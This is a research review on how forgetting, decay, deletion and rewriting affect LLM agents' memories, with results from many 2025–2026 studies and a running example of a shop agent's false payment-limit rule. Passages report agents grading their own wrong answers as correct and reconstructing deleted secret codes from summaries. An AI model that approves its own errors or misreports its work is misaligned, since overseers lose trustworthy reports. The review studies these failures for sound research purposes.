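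Xu and colleagues found that checking the stored result worked better. When agents with outdated experience sent the old request but then read back what the service had stored, they corrected the error in 94 of 97 runs. Telling every agent to read back its result raised success from 46% to 91% with complete documentation and from 23% to 69% with incomplete documentation. It also more than doubled the number of model calls.

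In the same experiment, 60% to 73% of the memory files that agents wrote after the first task recorded the field or value they had used, which gives a rough idea of how often agents write a method into their notes. If they copied false methods at that rate, c would be at least 0.6 instead of 0.1. In the model above, a record retrieved every other day would then leave three or more copies even if it were deleted at ten days.

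Forgetting also helps only if the agent tries again. In *Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing* (2026), four groups of agents with memory could retry items they had failed. They retried between 11% and 35% of these items, and between 11% and 38% of the retried items succeeded. Retrying raised the final success rates by at most 4.9 percentage points. The figures compare different memory designs, so they don't show whether forgetting would make an agent more likely to retry.

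False memories don't cause every failure that appears when an agent is given a memory. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) collected 355 failures on tasks that the same agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model compared each failure with one of the successful runs. It traced 52% of the failures to a memory the agent had followed, but only 20% of them to a memory that was itself wrong. In the other memory-related cases, the agent applied a sound lesson where it didn't fit, misused it, or overlooked a better one. Deleting every false memory would therefore have addressed only about a fifth of these failures.

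Lee and colleagues reduced such failures without deleting anything. Their system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to the log of the task it came from, and the agent can open the log when a lesson looks doubtful. In one case, an agent using another memory system failed a household task because it followed a rule that the task was finished once an object sat beside a lit lamp. The log behind that rule contradicted it. Adding links to the same lessons cut the failures caused by wrong or misapplied lessons from 26 to 13.

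### Keeping more than one explanation

Liao and colleagues try to stop self-reinforcing errors when the agent first writes them down. Their system, BeliefMem, stores several possible explanations of an observation, each with a confidence score. After a timeout, it might record both that a service has failed and that the service is limiting requests for the moment. A new explanation starts with a score p between 0.7 and 0.9, and supporting evidence raises it:

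p_new = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − Δ)

Here Δ is the strength of the new evidence, as rated by a language model. The score can't exceed 0.99, and evidence for a rival explanation cuts it to 0.25. When the agent searches its memory, it sees up to four explanations with their scores, so it has a reason to try the service again.

In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, an agent with BeliefMem completed 59.9% of tasks, compared with 54.0% for the best competing memory system, 38.0% for MemoryBank and 22.4% for no memory. Success fell to 28.7% when Liao and colleagues kept only the most likely explanation, but only to 51.8% when they kept every explanation and hid the scores, so most of the benefit in the game came from keeping alternatives. The scores mattered more on LoCoMo, where the full system reached 42.4 points, the version with hidden scores 28.5 and the version with one explanation 22.6.

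Researchers also tested BeliefMem on 102 memories that contradicted the best action and ranked high in searches that didn't return the correct conclusion. Each memory went through ten updates, each with a valid or misleading observation chosen at random. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many memories as a system that stored a single conclusion, and needed 4.75 updates on average.

Neither test reproduces the self-reinforcing part of the error. The researchers filled the ALFWorld memory with logs of expert play before testing began, so the agent's own mistaken actions never fed back into it. In the correction test, they supplied the valid observations themselves. An agent that avoids a service doesn't receive such observations. The experiments don't measure how often seeing a second explanation leads it to seek them out.

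The scoring formula has a weakness here too, because any evidence the model rates as support raises the score. Suppose the shop agent starts with a confidence of 0.7 in the $100 limit, and the model rates each successful split payment as weak support, with Δ = 0.1. After ten split payments, its confidence is about 0.90. By Bayes' rule it should still be 0.7, since those payments are no evidence of a limit. A single successful payment of $150 would lower the score to 0.25, but another timeout rated at 0.7 would raise it back to 0.78.

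BeliefMem also uses decay, which lowers a record's rank in searches as time passes. The clock restarts when new evidence arrives but not when the agent reads the record, which avoids the entrenchment described above. Decay made almost no difference to average success in ALFWorld, which was 59.8% without it and 59.9% with it. It appeared to help in unfamiliar rooms, where success rose from 56.0% to 61.2%, and to hurt in familiar ones, where success fell from 63.6% to 58.6%. But Liao and colleagues also ran the system with the decay rate set to 1, which multiplies every score by 1 and should be the same as no decay. That run reached 59.0% in unfamiliar rooms, which is three tasks out of 134 fewer than the run with decay.

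### Errors the agent grades as successes

The resupply argument depends on an agent making a given mistake much less often than it observes the corresponding truth. This condition fails when the agent regularly produces errors and approves them itself. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions and grade their own answers before storing them. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%.

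A further experiment tested how false memories affect a working agent, which answered 1,534 questions from BIRD, a test of writing database queries. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past cases with the grades it had given them. It wrote a query, graded it without seeing the right answer, and stored the new case. The agent got 32% of questions wrong when none of the retrieved cases was a wrong answer marked as correct, and 61% wrong when all of them were. The error rate also rose within each group of simple, moderate and challenging questions, so harder questions alone don't explain the increase.

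Asadolahi and colleagues describe the loop with two equations. Let p be the share of trusted cases that are in fact wrong. The agent's error rate on new questions is then

e = e₀ + κp

where e₀ is the error rate with a clean memory and κ measures how much bad cases raise it. Among the new cases that the agent marks as correct, the share that are wrong is

q = eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s)

where ℓ is the chance that it approves a wrong answer and s the chance that it approves a right one. They measured e₀ = 0.32, κ = 0.38, ℓ = 0.76 and s = 0.90. If bad memories had no effect on new answers, 28% of the trusted cases would be wrong. With the feedback, the share should settle at 45%, where p equals q. The observed share was 42%.

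Decay that deletes right and wrong cases at the same rate wouldn't lower that level. The mix in memory would still move toward the mix among new cases, and p would still settle at 45%, though faster deletion would get it there sooner. Emptying the memory would bring p down to zero, but the agent would then start storing approved mistakes again. The agent also answered slightly fewer queries correctly with no memory (52.4%) than with this one (54.0%).

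The agent improved when the researchers used signs of error that didn't come from its own opinion. They marked down a stored case if its query crashed, returned nothing when the question called for an answer, or filtered on a name that wasn't in the question. About 90% of the cases they flagged this way were wrong. The agent kept those cases but no longer saw them as successes, and its accuracy rose to 56.9%.

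Having a stronger model, GPT-5.4, regrade the answers had a much smaller effect. On the factual questions, it raised the correlation between stored grades and truth only from 0.22 to 0.32, while a checker that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81. A decay rule that spares memories because a model rates them important or confirmed could therefore protect the model's own mistakes.

The factual questions also allowed a direct comparison between removal guided by evidence and removal that ignores whether an answer is true. The agent trusted 144 answers, of which only 15 were correct. The researchers used outside evidence to withdraw trust from 123 answers and kept all 15 correct ones. Withdrawing trust from 123 answers at random lost about 13 of the 15.

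## Errors that outlive the record they came from

Suppose the shop's memory software deletes the agent's conclusions at a fixed age but keeps its task logs. By day 25 it has deleted the rule about the $100 limit, the weekly summary and the note on supplier B. It still has the log from day 3, which records that the agent paid $180 in two parts "to stay under the limit" and that both payments went through. It also has the logs of every large order since then, all showing that the agent split the payment.

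### How a log brings back a deleted rule

On day 26 the agent has to pay $240. It searches its logs for similar orders, finds several in which it split the payment and succeeded, and makes three payments of $80. Afterwards it writes down that large orders must go through in payments under $100. The false rule is back in memory, although the agent never reread the original.

Removing the words "to stay under the limit" from the logs might not prevent this. The agent made no payments over $100 while it believed in the limit, and the only one it ever tried got no reply, so the logs contain no successful payment over that amount. An agent that read only the amounts and outcomes could reasonably conclude again that there is a limit.

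Wang and colleagues call this cycle error reproduction. A faulty rule affects what the agent does, the log records what it did, and the agent later infers a new faulty rule from the log. They distinguish this from the simpler case where an agent retrieves a faulty rule and follows it.

They also set out what a deletion changes. Let S be the store of inferred rules, D the rules in S that descend from a particular parent, and M the logs. If a program deletes a set of rules R and leaves the logs alone, then

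S⁺ = S⁻ \ R, D⁺ = D⁻ \ R, M⁺ = M⁻

where the minus and plus signs mean before and after the deletion, and \ means "without". If R contains only the parent, D stays the same. Decay may remove the descendants later, but each one has its own clock, which started when the agent wrote it. A descendant written on the parent's last day still gets a full lifetime.

### The chance of completing the cycle

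Wang and colleagues divide one turn of the cycle into three probabilities. They apply these probabilities to "flagged" rules, because an evaluator often can't tell directly whether a rule is false. In their experiments, they flagged a rule if the agent's success rate on test tasks was at least five percentage points lower when it retrieved the rule than when it didn't.

- Exposure, q, is the chance that the logs behind a new rule include at least one that the agent produced with a flagged rule in its context.
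- Flagged output, α, is the chance that the new rule is itself flagged, given that exposure.
- Admission, η, is the chance that the memory stores the new rule, given both of the above.

The chance that the agent writes and stores a flagged rule in this way is q × α × η. With the invented values q = 0.5, α = 0.4 and η = 0.9, it is 0.18. A check that cut admission (η) to 0.3 would lower the chance to 0.06.

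Deleting the parent rule doesn't lower q straight away, because q depends on what the agent had read when it produced its logs. q falls as newer logs, produced without the rule, replace the old ones in search results, or when the program deletes the old logs too. In the shop, newer logs would help only if the agent had stopped splitting its payments.

The product describes a single occasion on which the agent writes a rule. Wang and colleagues don't claim that errors must accumulate or that performance must eventually fall, since maintenance can change all three probabilities. Unlike m in the copying model above, α doesn't count copies. A positive α also doesn't show that exposure did harm, because the agent might have written an equally bad rule from clean logs. The flag rests only on a correlation, so a sound rule could be flagged if the agent retrieved it mainly for difficult tasks.

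Wang and colleagues' evidence for the cycle itself is weak. In most of the six combinations of model and test, rules with a flagged parent were flagged more often than other rules. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. But they don't report how many rules were in each group, and difficult tasks could have produced flags on both parents and descendants.

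### What remains after a deletion

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, measured more directly how much information survives when its source is deleted. They gave an agent an invented secret code, had the memory software copy the record into a summary, and then deleted the original. When asked for the code, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave it exactly in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 cases with unfamiliar types of code and wording. Agents that went through the same steps without seeing the code never produced it, and neither did agents whose memory had no summaries.

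This result isn't very surprising, because the summary contained a word-for-word copy. In a second experiment, with three models, there was no complete copy anywhere. The memory held the three parts of each code in separate records, and the format for joining them was public. The models put the code back together in 62% to 99% of cases. When one part was missing, they never gave the whole code but often gave the other two parts. The shop's logs pose a similar problem, since together they could point to a limit that isn't written in any of them. But the agent would have to infer that limit, whereas Saleh and colleagues supplied the format.

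An agent that recovers deleted information may also store it again. In one test, Qwen recovered the deleted code in 76 cases. When it could write its answer back to memory, it gave the code again in a new session in all 76, compared with 64 when it couldn't. The other two models, Mistral and Phi-3, showed little or no such effect.

Recovery fell to zero when Saleh and colleagues removed every summary that drew on the deleted record and rebuilt those summaries from the remaining records. They could do this because their software kept a complete list of each summary's sources. Agents can also save skills, which are short written procedures taken from their own work. But Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Self-Evolution Backfires* that existing skill libraries don't record which earlier skills an agent was reading when it wrote a new one.

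Shang and colleagues let an agent add skills to a shared pool over five rounds of command-line tasks. Its success rate peaked in the third round, then fell to two points above its first-round level. Deleting the skills identified as harmful recovered 17% of the loss. Lin, Hao and colleagues report in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) that also deleting every skill derived from them recovered more of the loss, but not all of it. *SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write and revise their own skills, also found that incorrect early skills could do lasting harm.

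Shang and colleagues call this contamination "structurally irreversible". Wang and colleagues disagree, because a program can delete descendants too. The better recovery after removing descendants supports Wang and colleagues, but deleting them can also remove good skills. Shang and colleagues count a skill as a descendant if the earlier skill was in the agent's context when it wrote the new one. Their agent had the whole pool in context, so every skill from a later round descends from every skill in the first. Removing one bad first-round skill and its descendants would therefore remove everything the agent learned in later rounds.

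Lin and colleagues give figures for this cost from *Forget the Lineage*, whose system makes every recorded descendant of a deleted source unreadable. It counts everything the writing model could see as a source, whether or not the model used it. In tests on LoCoMo, the set of long conversations, the cost depended on how much the model read at once:

| What the model read when writing a memory | Memories lost after deleting 1% of turns | Score on later questions, before and after |
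| --- | --- | --- |
| A whole session | 73.0% | 27.8 → 13.8 |
| Four turns | 3.8% | 31.8 → 30.7 |

A designer who expects to trace and remove errors has good reason to have the model write each memory from a small amount of text.

Some systems keep an old record and mark it as replaced instead of deleting it, but the mark works only if the search takes it into account. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, stored a withdrawn company policy alongside its replacement in five memory systems. Two of the systems marked the withdrawn policy but still returned it above the new one, although one did so only after the researchers changed a default setting. Agents using these two systems took the forbidden action in 43.1% of trials. When the researchers filtered out marked records before the agent saw them, no agent took that action.

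### Discarding conclusions after one use

Wang and colleagues avoid having to trace stored rules by not storing any. In their system, Anti-Persistence, the agent retrieves logs of similar tasks before it starts work. It either reads the logs as they are or uses them to write temporary guidance. This guidance can be a pattern to imitate, an overall strategy or a list of mistakes to avoid. After the task, the system keeps the new log and discards the guidance.

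An extreme form of forgetting discards each conclusion after one task but keeps the evidence behind it permanently. Claude Code does the reverse, since its notes outlast its transcripts.

The researchers tested the design with three models, Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B-it. The tests were ALFWorld, WebShop, in which an agent looks for a product that matches a description, and ScienceWorld, a text game of elementary science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After each round, the researchers froze its memory and gave it a separate set of test tasks. They ran every combination three times. The averages after the tenth round, across all nine combinations of model and test, were:

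| What the memory keeps | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Logs, with temporary guidance for each task | 59.9% |
| Logs only | 53.5% |
| Logs and inferred rules | 49.3% |
| Inferred rules only | 49.0% |

Agents that stored rules alongside the logs did worse on average than agents that stored only the logs, and worse in seven of the nine combinations.

A second comparison better isolates the effect of storage. In both versions, the agent could write guidance for its current task, but one version discarded the guidance afterwards and the other stored it for later retrieval.

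| Model | Test | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-4-Scout | ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the guidance helped every time, but by very different amounts. Llama-4-Scout's success rate in ALFWorld doubled, while Qwen3-Coder-Next's rose by only 3.3 points.

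These results are good evidence against storing an agent's conclusions by default, but they don't show that error reproduction caused the difference. Temporary guidance still shapes the agent's actions, which are still logged, so an error can return through the logs in either version. Discarding the guidance prevents only the direct reuse of a conclusion. Some of the stored guidance may also have been sound for the original task but unsuitable for the next.

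Checking rules before storing them had mixed results. On WebShop with Qwen3-Coder-Next, having GPT-5.5 vet each new rule raised the success rate of a rules-only memory from 38.7% to 46.0%. However, adding the approved rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. Wang and colleagues also accept that discarding reliable knowledge has a downside. On 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and computer apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without stored skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones. In that small test, losing correct skills would have lowered the success rate by 17 percentage points, compared with 3 points for keeping incorrect ones.

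### A test of decay on feedback

Anti-Persistence also contains a form of decay. The agent decides how to use its logs by checking which approach worked on up to ten similar past tasks. Each past result has the weight

w = similarity × γ^(t_max − t)

where t is the result's position in the record of outcomes and t_max is the position of the newest result among those retrieved. A lower γ makes older results count for less.

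Wang and colleagues tried four values with Qwen3-Coder-Next. The table gives each half-life in recorded attempts:

| γ | Half-life | ALFWorld | WebShop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 34 attempts | 90.0% | 48.7% |
| 0.99 | 69 attempts | 87.3% | 44.7% |
| 0.998 | 346 attempts | 96.0% | 54.0% |
| 1 | No decay | 88.7% | 48.7% |

Very slow decay, at γ = 0.998, did best. Each agent attempted about 500 training tasks, so even the oldest results kept more than a third of their weight. The pattern is irregular, because γ = 0.99 did worse on both tests than either faster decay or no decay. With only three runs for each value, some of these differences may be chance. The best value was also the system's default, and the defaults also came first in Wang and colleagues' tests of three other settings, so the system may have been tuned around them.

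This decay applied only to feedback about which approach to use, and never removed a log or made one harder to retrieve. Wang and colleagues included the decay because they thought a result from when the memory was nearly empty may be a poor guide once the memory has grown, while the log of that attempt remains a useful example. The experiment therefore supports discounting old feedback slightly, but it didn't test whether forgetting old records removes errors.

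### Damage from repeated rewriting

Some memory systems, such as FadeMem, merge similar records instead of letting each one fade separately. A model writes the merged record, so merging can introduce errors that none of the originals contained.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested rewriting on entirely correct material. They chose 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, which involve working out how one colored grid turns into another. GPT-5.4 could solve all of them without memory. They then had it write lessons from the correct solutions and try the same puzzles again. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote its lessons from all the solutions together, but when it revised them after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to about 54% after ten passes.

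They repeated the experiment ten times with 33 puzzles that the model could solve without memory in at least one of ten attempts. Its average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass of rewriting and 38.5% after ten. The model had grouped unrelated puzzles together and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. When it saw only a narrow range of examples, it also wrote lessons that fitted them too closely.

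Stronger models had the same problem even with full control over their own memory. GPT-5.5 started at 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and fell to 68% by step 400. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40% and then fell to 18%.

Agents did better when they kept their original examples. When Zhang and colleagues let agents choose whether to keep, delete or summarize their examples, the agents mostly kept them and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarize in every round. Agents with summaries switched off did just as well. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that logs are safer to store than conclusions, although Zhang and colleagues expect that agents will eventually need some kind of summary because logs grow without limit.

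Rewriting also loses some kinds of information more than others. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models rewrite expert instructions thirty times without feedback on how well the instructions worked. The models then used their own rewrites on practical tasks. Their average pass rate fell by 7.1 percentage points after the first rewrite and by 14.6 after the thirtieth.

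To find out what had disappeared, Guo and colleagues asked each model to write its own instructions on the same topics ten times without seeing the expert's. Expert points that appeared in all ten versions survived thirty rewrites 84.2% of the time, compared with 23.1% for points that appeared in none. Restoring the missing points that appeared in none of the ten versions recovered most of the lost performance, so their loss had caused much of the decline.

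Guo and colleagues studied useful instructions, but the same bias could preserve a mistake. In the shop, a model might come up with a limit on order size as an explanation without being prompted, but the observation that a single $140 payment got no reply is specific to one day. If a model repeatedly rewrote the two together, it might keep the false rule and drop the observation that would help someone question it.

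A rewritten memory can sound more certain than its source. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, describe a conversation in which a user hoped to set up a sports academy. The memory software recorded that she was actively building one. Liu and Zhao followed memories through repeated rewriting and measured the share in which a plan or possibility had turned into a fact, or the reverse. With Gemma-4-31B, that share rose from 15.8% when the model first wrote the memories to 78.1% by the fourth round. The share with the wrong timing rose from 8.4% to 69.7%. The set of memories changed between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole increase.

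If FadeMem merged records in this way, the more confident version would also fade more slowly than the records it replaced.

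## Experiments on deleting unused records and deleting bad ones

A decay rule removes records the agent has stopped using, whether or not they are any good. The obvious alternative is to remove records that have led to poor results. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, compared the two directly. They used three agents, all running GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024:

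| Agent | Task | Test tasks | Starting records | Past cases read per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EHRAgent | Writes code to answer questions about hospital records | 2,392 | 100 | 4 |
| AgentDriver | Plans a car's path for the next three seconds | 2,000 | 180 | 1 |
| CIC-IoT Agent | Identifies which of 34 attacks a sample of network traffic shows | 1,200 | 100 | 3 |

Each record pairs a past task with what the agent did, such as a question and the code that answered it. Before a new task, the agent retrieves the most similar records and reads them as examples. A record is false if the agent got the task wrong. The memory contains no summaries or inferred rules, so a mistake spreads only when the agent imitates a false record and the program stores the result.

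### What to store in the first place

Xiong and colleagues first tried four rules for adding records, without deleting any. One kept only the starting records and another stored every new case. The other two stored a case only if a judge approved it. The coarse judge was a language model, or, for health records, simply the agent's own signal that it had finished. The strict judge compared the result with the correct answer, to simulate a person who checks every task. The table gives the success rate, with the final number of records in brackets:

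| Rule for adding | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add nothing | 16.89% (100) | 40.53% (180) | 60.25% (100) |
| Add everything | 13.04% (2,411) | 32.48% (2,125) | 60.00% (1,300) |
| Add what the coarse judge approves | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.03% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
| Add what the strict judge approves | 38.86% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |

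Agents that stored every new record did worse than agents that stored none, though the difference was trivial for intrusion detection. In driving, even storing only the records the coarse judge selected was worse than keeping just the 180 starting records.

On health records, the coarse judge approved about 1,780 new cases, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly in the whole run. So at least about 1,030 of the approved cases, or 58%, must have been wrong.

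Bad cases matter because the agents copy what they retrieve. The more closely a retrieved task resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's new output resembled the output stored with it. Xiong and colleagues call this experience following. It helps when the stored output is right, but otherwise the agent repeats the error. As the memory grows, the agent finds closer matches, so it copies more.

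To measure the effect of the errors alone, the researchers compared the driving agent with an error-free version. Both retrieved the same past cases for each task, but the error-free version was given the correct path in each case instead of the one the agent had planned. The ordinary agent did worse from the beginning. When it stored everything, or whatever the coarse judge approved, the gap widened over time, as one would expect if stored errors produce further errors. With the strict judge, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better than the error-free version.

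Bad records did damage even when the driving agent stored nothing new. When Xiong and colleagues added random noise to the paths in its starting records, its success rate fell quickly within 500 tasks.

With the errors removed from both, the coarse memory performed about as well as the full memory, which had nearly twice as many records. It therefore seemed possible that an agent could delete many of its records without performing much worse.

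### Two rules for deleting

The first deletion rule removes records the agent has rarely used. Let f(t) be the number of times the agent has retrieved a record up to task t. The program deletes the record if

f(t) − f(t′) ≤ α

where t′ is the start of the latest period. For health records the period was 200 tasks and α was 0, so a record survived if the agent had retrieved it at least once in the period. For the other two agents the period was 300 tasks and α was 1, so a record needed two retrievals. Xiong and colleagues describe this as a simplified form of forgetting curves like MemoryBank's. It has no gradual fading, but it responds to the same thing, which is recent use.

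The rule also limits the memory's size. The health-record agent makes 800 retrievals in 200 tasks, so at most 800 records can remain after each check, however long the agent has been running.

The second rule looks at what happened when the agent used a record. The program deletes a record if

f(t) > n and (1/f(t)) × ΣΦ ≤ β

where Φ is the judge's score for a task on which the agent retrieved that record, and the sum runs over all such tasks. The condition on n, which was 5, prevents the program from condemning a record after one or two unlucky tasks. With the strict judge, a health record had to go with success at least 70% of the time. The threshold was 30% with the coarse judge, and 50% for intrusion detection. The driving agent lost a record if its average error when using that record was more than twice the limit for a successful path. When an agent reads several past cases at once,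 all of them share the credit or blame for the result.

Xiong and colleagues also combined the two rules. They write the combination as a product, which would delete a record only if it met both rules' criteria for deletion. That would delete fewer records than either rule alone, but the combined rule left the smallest memory in every test, so in practice it must have deleted records that met either rule's criteria.

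| Judge | Deletion rule | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | None | 38.89% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |
| Strict | Disuse | 39.04% (302) | 50.94% (467) | 61.83% (148) |
| Strict | Results | 42.65% (784) | 51.81% (846) | 67.67% (755) |
| Strict | Combined | 42.88% (248) | 49.81% (323) | 63.50% (82) |
| Coarse | None | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.04% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
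| Coarse | Disuse | 30.30% (379) | 36.39% (426) | 59.58% (163) |
| Coarse | Results | 32.04% (1,818) | 34.02% (1,019) | 53.08% (1,115) |
| Coarse | Combined | 29.52% (377) | 35.63% (372) | 53.83% (160) |

### What disuse deletion corrected

Deleting unused records worked very well as a way to save space. It removed 60% to 85% of the records, and success rates hardly changed. The largest rise was 0.15 percentage points and the largest fall was 1.5. Sampling error alone is about 1 to 1.4 points with this many tasks, so none of these changes means much.

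Any error correction should be easiest to see in the coarse judge's health-record memory. More than half of the cases added to it were wrong, and the strict judge's cleaner memory gave an accuracy 7.5 points higher, so removing mistakes could have helped a lot. Disuse deletion removed four-fifths of the records, and accuracy went from 31.35% to 30.30%. Accuracy should have risen if the rule had removed wrong cases faster than right ones. The judge kept approving new mistakes throughout the run, which may have hidden a small benefit, but the rule seems to have removed right and wrong cases at about the same rate.

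### What results-based deletion corrected

With the strict judge, results-based deletion raised accuracy by 3.8 points on health records and 4.3 on intrusion detection. The gain on driving was under a point and could be due to chance. The strict judge had already kept wrong answers out of the memory, so most of the records the rule then deleted must have been correct. The gains are therefore not good evidence that deleting bad records corrects errors.

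Xiong and colleagues explain the gain by what they call misaligned experience replay, in which past cases closely resemble a new task but give the agent little it can use. On health records, the deleted cases resembled the new tasks about as closely as the retained ones did, but the agent's output followed them much less closely. The rule mainly removed unhelpful examples. In the driving test, some stored paths were also imperfect, because the strict judge accepted any path within the error limit.

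When the memory did contain many mistakes, the same coarse judge that had admitted them also determined which records to delete. On health records, results-based deletion left the memory only 63 records smaller and changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. It lowered the success rate by three points in driving and by 7.6 points in intrusion detection (from 60.67% to 53.08%).

The intrusion detection memory ended up with 1,115 records under this rule, compared with 1,083 without any deletion. The judge must have approved at least 1,015 of the 1,200 new cases, although only about 637 were right. Without deletion, it had approved 983, of which at most 728 were right. So the judge approved more of the agent's work even though less of it was right. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the judge mistook good results for bad ones and deleted helpful examples. An agent left with worse examples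 would then make more mistakes that the same judge would approve.

The same judge always controlled both adding and deleting, so no run had a strict judge delete records from a memory that a coarse judge had filled. That combination would be the most direct test of whether results-based deletion can correct errors.

Disuse deletion needs no judge, so a bad judge's errors don't affect it. In intrusion detection with the coarse judge, it scored 6.5 points higher than results-based deletion. A designer without a reliable way to score results would do better to delete unused records than apparently bad ones, but should expect this to reduce the memory's size without improving its accuracy.

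Neither rule would remove the shop agent's belief in a $100 payment limit, which the agent uses often and with apparent success.

The driving agent showed similar trends with two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. All three models are now old, and a newer one might be less likely to copy a bad example.

### When the kind of task changes

Xiong and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent's work changes. They sorted the health-record questions and the driving tasks into three groups of similar tasks and gave the agents one group after another, using the strict judge. Overall performance stayed close to that on mixed tasks. In driving, adding records without deleting any did better than the combined rule had on mixed tasks.

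On health records, results-based deletion did worse than the combined rule, so removing unused records seems to have helped. One likely reason is that a record's average score changes slowly. Suppose the agent has retrieved a record for 20 tasks, all successful, and its work then changes. At a threshold of 70%, the program would delete the record only after the agent had retrieved it for nine failed tasks in a row. Disuse deletion can remove it after one period without a retrieval.

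This is some evidence that forgetting helps an agent adapt. However, the old records had only become less relevant. A correct answer to an earlier question was still correct, so the experiment doesn't show how either rule treats records that have become false.

The combined rule also worked when the health-record memory was capped at 100 records. The program deleted unused records first and then, if too many remained, the one with the worst average results. The agent still did better than with its 100 starting records.

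### Tests of complete forgetting systems

Most other tests compare whole memory systems, in which forgetting is only one part. FadeMem, for example, combines decay with merging and a check for contradictions. Wei and colleagues tested it on 30 days of simulated conversations, and it retained 82.1% of critical facts, such as a user's preferences, while using 55% of the storage. The best competing system, Mem0, retained 78.4% and used 100%. A system that deletes nothing should retain everything, so this measure presumably also reflects facts that the software failed to record or couldn't find again.

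On LoCoMo questions that require several facts, FadeMem scored 29.43 and Mem0 28.37. Wei and colleagues then removed parts of their system one at a time:

| Version | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Full system | 29.43 |
| Without the check for contradictions | 22.88 |
| Without separate long-term and short-term layers | 19.45 |
| Without merging | 13.63 |

The FadeMem experiments never removed decay alone, so decay's contribution is unknown and could even be negative. Without merging, FadeMem scored less than half as much as Mem0, perhaps because decay deleted facts that merging would have preserved in a longer-lasting record. A run with neither decay nor merging would help settle this.

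Wei and colleagues tested FadeMem on some false or outdated information by adding 4,075 conflicts to the simulated conversations. When two records contradicted each other, FadeMem chose the right way to handle them 66.2% of the time, compared with 62.3% for Mem0. Afterwards, the facts in memory were consistent in 78.0% of cases with FadeMem and 71.4% with Mem0. But a language model found these contradictions by comparing records, without using decay. The researchers also didn't check whether a false record had already influenced others.

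Alqithami compared forgetting policies more directly, in simulations where groups of 15 agents talked, planned and worked together. There were six policies, five limits on memory size and ten runs of each combination. The paper's abstract gives the best overall score to a hybrid policy, at 0.911, but the results put that policy last:

| Policy | What it deletes first | Overall score | Coherence | Goals completed |
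| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Any record | 0.635 | 0.667 | 0.078 |
| First-in-first-out | The oldest record | 0.602 | 0.529 | 0.061 |
| Priority decay | The least valuable record for its size | 0.601 | 0.604 | 0.071 |
| Least recently used | The record unread for longest | 0.590 | 0.501 | 0.058 |
| Hybrid | A mixture, with some summarizing | 0.589 | 0.590 | 0.069 |

The sixth policy, which replaces groups of records with summaries, has no reported score.

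Random deletion did well partly because the overall score rewards policies that use few resources. The score also rewards accurate remarks about other people but doesn't penalize an agent for making hardly any, so almost every policy got full marks on that part. On coherence, random deletion beat deleting the least recently used record by a wide margin. Alqithami suggests that random deletion disrupts a pattern in which agents keep retrieving stale fragments and contradicting themselves. That would fit the problem with recall refresh, but the explanation is only a guess because the benchmark doesn't count stale or false records.

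Alqithami didn't test a version that kept everything. The closest comparison is between memory size limits, which ranged from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Agents with smaller limits forgot much more, but the limit made no significant difference to any measure, probably because only a small part of the memory ever reached the model. The agents also completed so few goals that the test may have been too hard to reveal a difference.

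Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HeLa-Mem*, did switch forgetting off while leaving the rest of their system alone. HeLa-Mem links memories that it retrieves together and strengthens the link each time. It deletes a memory only if its links are weak, it has been inactive for a long time and there has been no recent access. On LoCoMo, with GPT-4o-mini, the scores were:

| Type of question | With forgetting | Without forgetting |
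| --- | --- | --- |
| Several facts combined | 36.04 | 36.71 |
| Dates and times | 46.23 | 46.50 |
| Open-domain | 29.50 | 30.58 |
| Single fact | 45.04 | 45.24 |

The system scored slightly higher without forgetting on all four types of question, but Zhu and colleagues report a lower average without forgetting (34.28) than with it (34.74). The average can't be lower if both averages give the question types the same weights. A plain average of the four scores is 39.8 without forgetting and 39.2 with it.

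Zhu and colleagues say that forgetting had little effect because the conversations were short (about 300 turns), and that it would matter more in longer ones. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The comparison also isolates only deletion, because a separate term in the search formula lowers the scores of old memories, with a time constant of 60 days. LoCoMo's questions are about what people said in a conversation, so the test didn't measure false beliefs.

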